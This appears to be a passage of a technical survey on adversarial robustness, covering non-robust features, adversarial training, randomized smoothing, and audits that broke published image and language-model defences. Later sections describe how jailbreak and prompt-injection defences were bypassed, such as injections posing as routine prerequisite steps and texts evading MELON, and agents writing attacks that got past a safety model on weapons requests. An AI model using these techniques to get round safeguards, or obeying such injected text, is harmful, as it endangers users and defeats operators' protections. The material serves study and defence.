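The value of d is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network's region. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost every image. In a simplified model, each dimension in which the region does not extend adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance between the region and a random image. A 10-dimensional region does not extend in 3,062 dimensions, which add about 510. For a 3,060-dimensional region, only 12 dimensions remain, and the total is 2 plus an amount that depends on the region's width.

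In tests of 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, and their regions lay further from random images. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. Most samples from these regions still looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable horses, dogs or deer.

These are correlations, and adversarial training might change both quantities without one causing the other. The sampling method also links the measurements, because each search starts from noise, which varies in every dimension, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the region lies close to the starting points, the samples will still be nearly noise, which alone will make d high.

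### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues start from the fact that ordinary training rewards only accuracy. A network will therefore use any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if this is still true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change r to each image:

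average over (x, y) of [ the minimum of y · f(x + r) over all permitted r ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong to a person:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
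2. They chose a target class for each training image. One version of the set used random targets. The other always used the next class in the list, so that every dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network give the target label, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is a change of about two brightness levels out of 255 per value.
4. They saved the altered image with the target as its label.
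5. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The last row is the most informative, because in that training set everything a person can see in a picture of a frog goes with the label "horse". A network that learned only visible features would call a normal frog a horse. To label it correctly, the network must have learned something else that goes with the label "frog", and the only other source was the small changes PGD had made to pictures of dogs. Since the same patterns helped with unaltered photographs of frogs, they must occur in real frog pictures. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the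 scores were 87.9 per cent with random targets and 64.4 per cent with fixed ones, but high scores are easier to get on that set because more than half of its original categories are dogs.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. The new images should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network.

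| Training method and images | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images gave an ordinary training method some robustness, so the data must be part of the cause. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that reverses a feature in one network reverses it in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The designs that learned most from it were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

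### Replies to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments on these experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether PGD had added faint traces of visible features to the altered images. A linear classifier that used only ten demonstrably robust features was trained on the random-target set and classified 23.5 per cent of normal images correctly, so part of that version's 63.3 per cent may come from such traces. When trained on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain that version's 43.7 per cent.

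Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when none of the images have been altered. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 per cent of test images right, and had it label the 50,000 training images. Wallace then trained a fresh network on only the 18,768 images that the first network got wrong, using its wrong labels. The fresh network got 49.7 per cent of normal test images right. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the fresh networks in Ilyas's experiment were partly copying the original one.

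Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their result also held when the fresh network had a different design, so the fresh network could not have copied the original's weights. It could have copied only the features that the original used, and those would not help on normal images unless they were predictive. They also cited an experiment in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) as evidence against the copying explanation.

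Nakkiran had designed an attack that avoids shared features. It looks for a change that makes one network give the target label while ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, still give the correct one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment, using images from this attack and from ordinary PGD:

| Attack | Success on the network attacked | Success on a new network | Accuracy on normal images after training on the altered ones |
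|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The L2 budget was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas's group, so the PGD figures are not directly comparable with theirs. Both attacks in the table produced images whose labels matched the original network's answers, but a new network learned to classify normal photographs only from PGD's images, so matching labels are not enough for this kind of learning. Networks trained on the images from Nakkiran's attack learned from the visible content instead, and gave normal photographs the next class's label more than 70 per cent of the time.

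Nakkiran's results also show that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Another demonstration used the task of telling nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can do this perfectly and withstand very large changes. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted almost every wrong label changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such flaws exist, but maintain that fixing them would not remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features.

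Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, and regards these features as shortcuts specific to training with labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how far an attack manipulates non-robust features, so that tests can report the two kinds of weakness separately. Non-robust features may also cause errors without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs that robust models classify better than ordinary models, and attributes the difference to these features.

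### More features than dimensions

Ilyas's account concerns the data and doesn't explain how a network stores the patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in a space whose dimensions are the numbers a layer produces. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others.

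Overlap between a network's stored features rarely matters on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 changes the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. The small effects add up as in Goodfellow's linear explanation, with stored features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had only 20 dimensions for 100 features. They controlled how many features a network stored by changing how often each one occurred in the data. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number stored. In a full-size image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by training a second network to break the first one's activity into separate features. This worked better on robust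 networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of an image network, PGD examples activated about 2.8 times as many features as normal images did.

Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-size network, so the experiments don't show how much of such a network's vulnerability superposition causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects superposition with Ilyas's account, proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features and so leaves it fewer features to store. If so, the reduced overlap between features in robust networks could be a by-product of dropping the non-robust ones rather than the main reason the networks are robust.

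### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that is flat around every training image, which a linear model can't do. Ordinary training doesn't look for such a function. Adversarial training does, by choosing the weights w that minimise the worst-case loss:

the minimum over w of { average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′; w), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ] }

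The attacker solves the inner maximisation problem, and the defender solves the outer minimisation problem. At each training step, the program attacks the current network and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This changes the network, so the next step needs new attacks. With seven PGD steps per image, as in Ilyas's experiments, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the program minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss that may be too low.

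In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0 to 70.90 per cent at an L2 budget of 0.5, but lowered normal accuracy from 95.25 to 90.83 per cent. Non-robust features offer a simple explanation for this trade-off. Suppose a visible feature predicts the label 90 per cent of the time, and a faint, non-robust pattern predicts it 99 per cent of the time but can always be reversed by an attacker. A classifier that uses the faint pattern is 99 per cent accurate normally and always wrong under attack, while one that uses the visible feature is 90 per cent accurate in both cases.

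Gorton and Lewis suggest that the trade-off may also exist because a robust network can store fewer features than a non-robust one of the same size, if robustness requires less superposition. The amount of data may matter too. Ilyas and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which learning an accurate classifier takes one example, but learning a robust one takes a number proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions.

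The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is common but not universal. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on normal digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and a larger network reached about 0.78 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The amount of accuracy a robust model must lose therefore depends on the data, and nobody has established the minimum loss for photographs.

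### Proofs from random noise

A stronger attack might still break an adversarially trained network, whereas a proof sets a lower bound on its robust accuracy. If a model classifies 60 per cent of test images correctly under the best attack, and a proof guarantees correct answers on 49 per cent, its robust accuracy lies between the two. Exact methods can determine whether an attack can succeed on each image, but as of 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks of moderate size.

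Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network's internal structure. They build a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each value in the image. If the top label has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up has probability pB, no change with an L2 norm below R can alter the new classifier's answer, where

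R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The proof is short when there are only two classes. A change r to the image shifts all its noisy copies by a distance ‖r‖. Cohen and colleagues consider all networks that give the top label with probability pA before the shift. The one that gives it least often afterwards has a flat boundary at right angles to r. For that network, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖r‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖r‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With the same numbers, this limit is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16 again. Every other network gives the top label at least as often, so its probability also stays above one half within this radius. No larger radius can be proved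 from pA and pB alone.

The original network has to recognise images under noise far larger than the changes the guarantee covers, so Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images. Ilyas and colleagues expect noise to disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones, which would explain why the method helps.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report these results, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

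| L2 radius | Share of images right and certified | Normal accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate is statistical, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. In everyday use, the classifier takes fewer samples and declines to answer when the vote is close. An attacker can exploit this by finding a change within the radius that splits the vote, so that the classifier often gives no answer. The certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

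The guarantee covers only changes that are small in L2, so it may not cover a rotation of the picture. It also gives little protection when an attacker can change every pixel. A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 values, and changing each by ε produces an L2 norm of about 388ε. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers an L∞ change of only 0.003, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. The usual ImageNet test allows a change of four levels.

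## Re-testing published defences with attacks built for them

Most defences have no proof like Cohen's. The evidence for them is that certain attacks failed, and the researchers who propose a defence usually choose those attacks themselves. Since 2017, other researchers have repeatedly re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for the defence being tested. Nearly all of these defences were much weaker than first reported.

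### How to build an adaptive attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first read the paper that proposes a defence, looking for reasons its tests might have missed an attack. They then read the source code, because what the program does matters more than the theory behind it. In a complicated defence, one or two parts often provide all the protection, and attacking those parts alone may be enough to defeat it.

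The next step is to check for gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of it:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
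- A much larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these should happen if the gradient search is working properly.

Some defences mask the gradient with a step such as rounding. If a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7, so the gradient at 0.66 is zero and the search stalls. Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the network's answer, but uses a smooth function with similar outputs to compute the gradient. If the defence passes the image through a function p that changes it only slightly, the attacker can compute the gradient as though p did nothing:

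∇ₓL(f(p(x); w), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u; w), y), evaluated at u = p(x)

Suppose the loss rises by 4 for each unit of brightness in the rounded pixel. BPDA then gives a gradient of 4 instead of zero, so the attacker keeps brightening the original pixel. When it reaches 0.75, the rounded value jumps to 0.8 and the loss rises.

Other defences change the image or the network at random each time they run. A gradient from one run may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over k runs:

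g = (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(tⱼ(x); w), y)

Here tⱼ is the j-th random change. This method, expectation over transformation, finds images that fool the network under most of the random changes.

Finally, the attack has to target the whole system. If a detector screens the images, the attack's loss must favour images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used a loss that did not measure success properly, so even a perfect search could have failed. They recommend starting with plain gradient steps and a simple loss, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose, and adding complications only when that attack fails.

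### Why testers combine attacks

Suppose a classifier labels all 100 test images correctly. One attack makes it mislabel 40 of them and another makes it mislabel 35, so robust accuracy is 60 per cent against the first attack and 65 per cent against the second. If 15 images are mislabelled under both attacks, the two together succeed on 40 + 35 − 15 = 60 images, and robust accuracy is at most 40 per cent.

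Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend using the best attack for each image. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the classifier is still right about image x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

average over x of [ the minimum over a of s(a, x) ] ≤ the minimum over a of [ the average over x of s(a, x) ]

In the example, the left side is 40 per cent and the right side is 60 per cent. If the two attacks had broken entirely different images, the left side would have been 25 per cent and the right side would not have changed.

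### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017, several groups had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers against three attackers. One did not know the detector existed, another knew how it worked but had to attack a substitute for it, and the third knew everything about it.

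Grosse and colleagues built a detector by adding an eleventh class, for adversarial examples, to a digit classifier. It caught 98.5 per cent of the examples from an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the network with the extra class, the attack succeeded every time. The average L2 size of the changes to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against an attacker who did not know about it, because catching 70 per cent of adversarial images meant rejecting 40 per cent of normal ones.

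The most resistant detector ran the network 30 times with different parts switched off at random, and rejected any image on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60 per cent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and a tester who stopped there would have reported a working defence. The detector measured disagreement in probabilities, which gave the search the same poorly scaled gradients that had hindered earlier attacks. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and looked for one change that fooled them all. This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but it needed larger changes. On MNIST they averaged 3.68 and were nearly visible, and on CIFAR-10 they were about five times as large as before but still invisible.

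Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against the fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the ten because the original code was not available, so their versions may differ slightly from the originals.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, some by accident. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model each paper had stated.

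One of the six defences, by Xie and colleagues, resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. In the original paper, the strongest attack left the defended classifier 32.8 per cent accurate on images it normally got right. Xie and colleagues had considered it computationally impossible to attack many more of the random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

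Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, though only against a weak attack, it had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031. Examples transferred from another network lowered its accuracy to 67 per cent, and a transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack is one of the five signs of masking. BPDA lowered the accuracy to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

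The two defences that did not mask gradients kept the robustness reported in their papers. One was Mądry's adversarial training, which still had 47 per cent accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031. The other was a variant of it with lower reported robustness.

### Thirteen defences, 2020

Researchers proposing new defences responded to these audits by running adaptive attacks themselves. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none did so in 2017, about a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported every result. All thirteen were less robust than originally reported, and most were no more robust than an undefended network.

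The attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had used only one kind of attack when a different kind would have broken the defence.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence kept only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero. Even tiny changes to an image altered which outputs were kept, so the loss jumped and the gradient at one point was no guide to the loss nearby. Xiao and colleagues designed the defence to have this effect, and reported 50.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent.

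A detector called The Odds Are Odd added noise to each image and rejected it if the network's scores changed in an unusual way. Its reported detection rate was 71.4 per cent. It caught standard attacks easily because PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its raw scores matched those of a normal image from another class. Detection fell to 17 per cent, or 10 per cent for a more elaborate version of the detector. When they also averaged over the noise, detection fell to zero.

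In a third case, the defence relied on random sampling and gave a wrong answer on unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could therefore send the same image repeatedly, without altering it, until the classifier made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting the paper. One group did not respond, and the other twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that the ideas behind the defences helped, but not that the ideas were worthless. They also argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

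### SABRE, 2024

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) re-tested SABRE, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Diallo and Patras had reported, in a paper accepted by a leading security conference, that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded against SABRE 11 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent against the best earlier defence.

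The paper's own results contained warning signs. It reported 92.66 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.5, enough to turn every image plain grey. A speech classifier was 83.57 per cent accurate on unaltered recordings but 95.68 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack.

The cause was a mistake in the test code. It applied BPDA to the filter, so the attack used the gradient of a function that returns its input unchanged. The filter already had a usable gradient, which BPDA hid. Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0 per cent. On MNIST it fell below 5 per cent, then to 0 per cent when Carlini also increased the attack steps from 7 to 100.

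Diallo and Patras revised the code three times, and Carlini attacked each version:

| Version | Change to the defence | Change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Rounded pixels, with a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
| Third | Rounded pixels to eight levels, which made the gradient zero | Ignored the rounding when computing gradients | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
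| Fourth | Removed the rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

The second version's 79 per cent on MNIST came from rounding every pixel to black or white, which removes most small changes to a handwritten digit. Rounding alone had done better in a 2017 test, where attacks succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in the second version. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network for the second version because Diallo and Patras had not yet released theirs. They later released one, which Carlini used for the third version.

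Diallo and Patras replied that they had used "adaptive attack" to mean picking the strongest of several standard attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed for SABRE and attacks that don't use gradients to be outside the scope of their paper. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also choose to ignore them, so a white-box threat model already includes gradient-free attacks.

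### Twelve defences for language models, 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported a similar audit of twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's safeguards, and others to stop prompt injections, which come from someone other than the user. Their designers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs such as GCG that nobody had adapted to the defence.

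Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. In each, the attacker proposes a text, sees how well it works, keeps the most promising attempts and tries again.

Gradient attacks used GCG to choose token swaps. Nasr and colleagues found this family unreliable on text and used it against only one defence.

In each session of the reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model spent five rounds writing a text, receiving the defended model's reply and a score, and revising the text. After a group of sessions, a training program adjusted the attacking model's weights to make its more successful approaches more likely. Against one defence, the attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them.

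The search attacks left the attacking model's weights unchanged. A program kept a varied pool of earlier attempts and repeatedly prompted a language model to improve on a selection of them. Another model scored each new attempt from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not have shown which failures were close to working. The search could send up to 800 queries per test case.

The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote prompt injections against an AI agent doing simulated office tasks, watched how it responded, and earned more points for shorter injections.

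The table gives results for the automated attacks. The success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack eventually found a text that worked.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
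| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 94% |
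| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's figure, for example, was 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks. The rates in the table don't rank the defences, because the tests used different models and tasks.

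Many of the successful injections did not look malicious. One type presented the attacker's task as a routine step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not help against this, and the classifiers could not block such texts without also blocking many ordinary ones. The search got past MELON by finding texts that told the agent to behave harmlessly if it was only summarising a file, which is its task in MELON's second run.

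Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, since many of them attempted each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that works. Against MELON, 0 to 2.4 per cent of submissions worked, depending on the model.

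Some combinations of model and defence resisted attack better than the table suggests. The search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but in 47 per cent with Spotlighting and 49 per cent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would break these too, but they did not run one. The classifiers also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74 per cent without it.

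### Are the attackers too powerful?

These audits give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power. A developer could object that no defence will look good against such an attacker, and that real attackers have less time, money and information. Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break. They accept that security can depend on how much computing an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. A defence that can be broken within a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips offers no such protection. Athalye and colleagues had similarly argued that an image model is no more robust if generating an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

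The attacks on language models also took less effort than the objection implies. When the search succeeded, it typically found its first working text after 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

Some defences hold up under these rules. In the 2018 audit, adversarial training kept 47 per cent accuracy against attackers with unlimited computing power. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted material, because the team's attacks were certain to fail in most of the test cases. An injected instruction can't add a step to a plan that is already fixed. But these defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read untrusted material before it can decide what to do.

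The objection is stronger when deciding whether to deploy a defence. Nasr and colleagues agree that classifiers can stop unsophisticated attackers. A success rate after hundreds of attempts doesn't show how many attackers would give up sooner, or how many the system's owner would notice and block.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, attribute much of the difficulty to the lack of a perturbation budget for text, meaning a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. For images, the budget keeps changes small enough that the correct label stays the same, but instructions for building a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so there is no natural limit on the prompt. Without a limit, testers can't search the permitted inputs thoroughly, and designers have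 no basis for proving that a defence works on all of them.

Measuring success is harder too. Anyone can check whether a network has mislabelled a cat as a dog, but whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers usually leave the decision to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack may fool this judge as well as the target. A defence that used the same judge to block replies would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful ones.

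Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured the reliability of one such judge in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. When the judge was given the same reply twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7 per cent of the time. It also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second judge classed 167 of those as successful attacks. Counting the 240 replies as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences.

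Companies also change their models without notice, often to block newly reported attacks. This protects users, but other researchers then can't repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues consider the more optimistic view that the field has only moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that the typical case may have improved, but see little progress in the worst case. They suggest that papers state whether they are reporting a practical danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, like the earlier one of small changes to images.

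### Stacks of safeguards

Companies often place several safeguards around a model in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), an early test of this idea on images, found that combinations of weak defences were not much harder to break than the individual defences.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same inputs. If one layer lets through a share p₁ of attacks and another lets through p₂, the share that gets past both is

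p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each layer lets through 10 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 1 per cent gets past both. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 per cent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests. The main attack, run three times, assembled prompts from a pool of fluent sentences and improved them over 30 rounds. Without safeguards, it succeeded on 74 per cent of requests. A guard model, a separate language model that checks requests and replies, reduced this to 3 per cent. One other safeguard reduced it to 65 per cent, and the remaining five made no measurable difference.

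Several of those five had looked effective against other attacks. A filter for unnatural text blocked every prompt with a computed suffix like GCG's but none of the fluent prompts. A detector that read the model's internal activity blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests but none of the prompts optimised to evade it.

Testing the layers separately gave a poor prediction for the whole stack. Without the guard model, 47 per cent of requests got past all six remaining layers when the researchers attacked each layer separately, but 57 per cent got through when they attacked the six together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance probably explains part of it. Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model each succeeded on 74 per cent of requests, but their correlation of 0.62 implies that both would succeed on only about 67 per cent. Counting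 only the requests that succeed in every run therefore lowers the predicted figure even when there are no safeguards.

The full stack let through 2.3 per cent of attacks, compared with 3.0 per cent for the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, while the model with only the guard refused 26 and the unprotected model refused 8.

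The guard model's result depended on the attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's second attack, a language model rewrote the request based on the target's reply. This attack tried about 24 prompts per request instead of 720 and did much worse against every other safeguard, but it got past the guard 19 per cent of the time. All these figures come from single-message attacks on small, older models, so they may not hold for the larger systems that companies now run.

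### Attacks written by AI agents

Building an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, which limits how many defences anyone re-tests. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the work by giving them the code of published image defences and asking them to break each one. The paper's agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as student exercises, but only 13 per cent of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real defences. These figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to current models.

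By March 2026, AI agents were inventing attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes a loop in which coding agents such as Claude Code write a white-box attack program for language models, test it, and build on the results without human help. The programs outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model from OpenAI, they succeeded on up to 80 per cent of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while no existing method exceeded 50 per cent. The agents had not seen these requests during development. Methods the agents developed on unrelated models also worked for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign.

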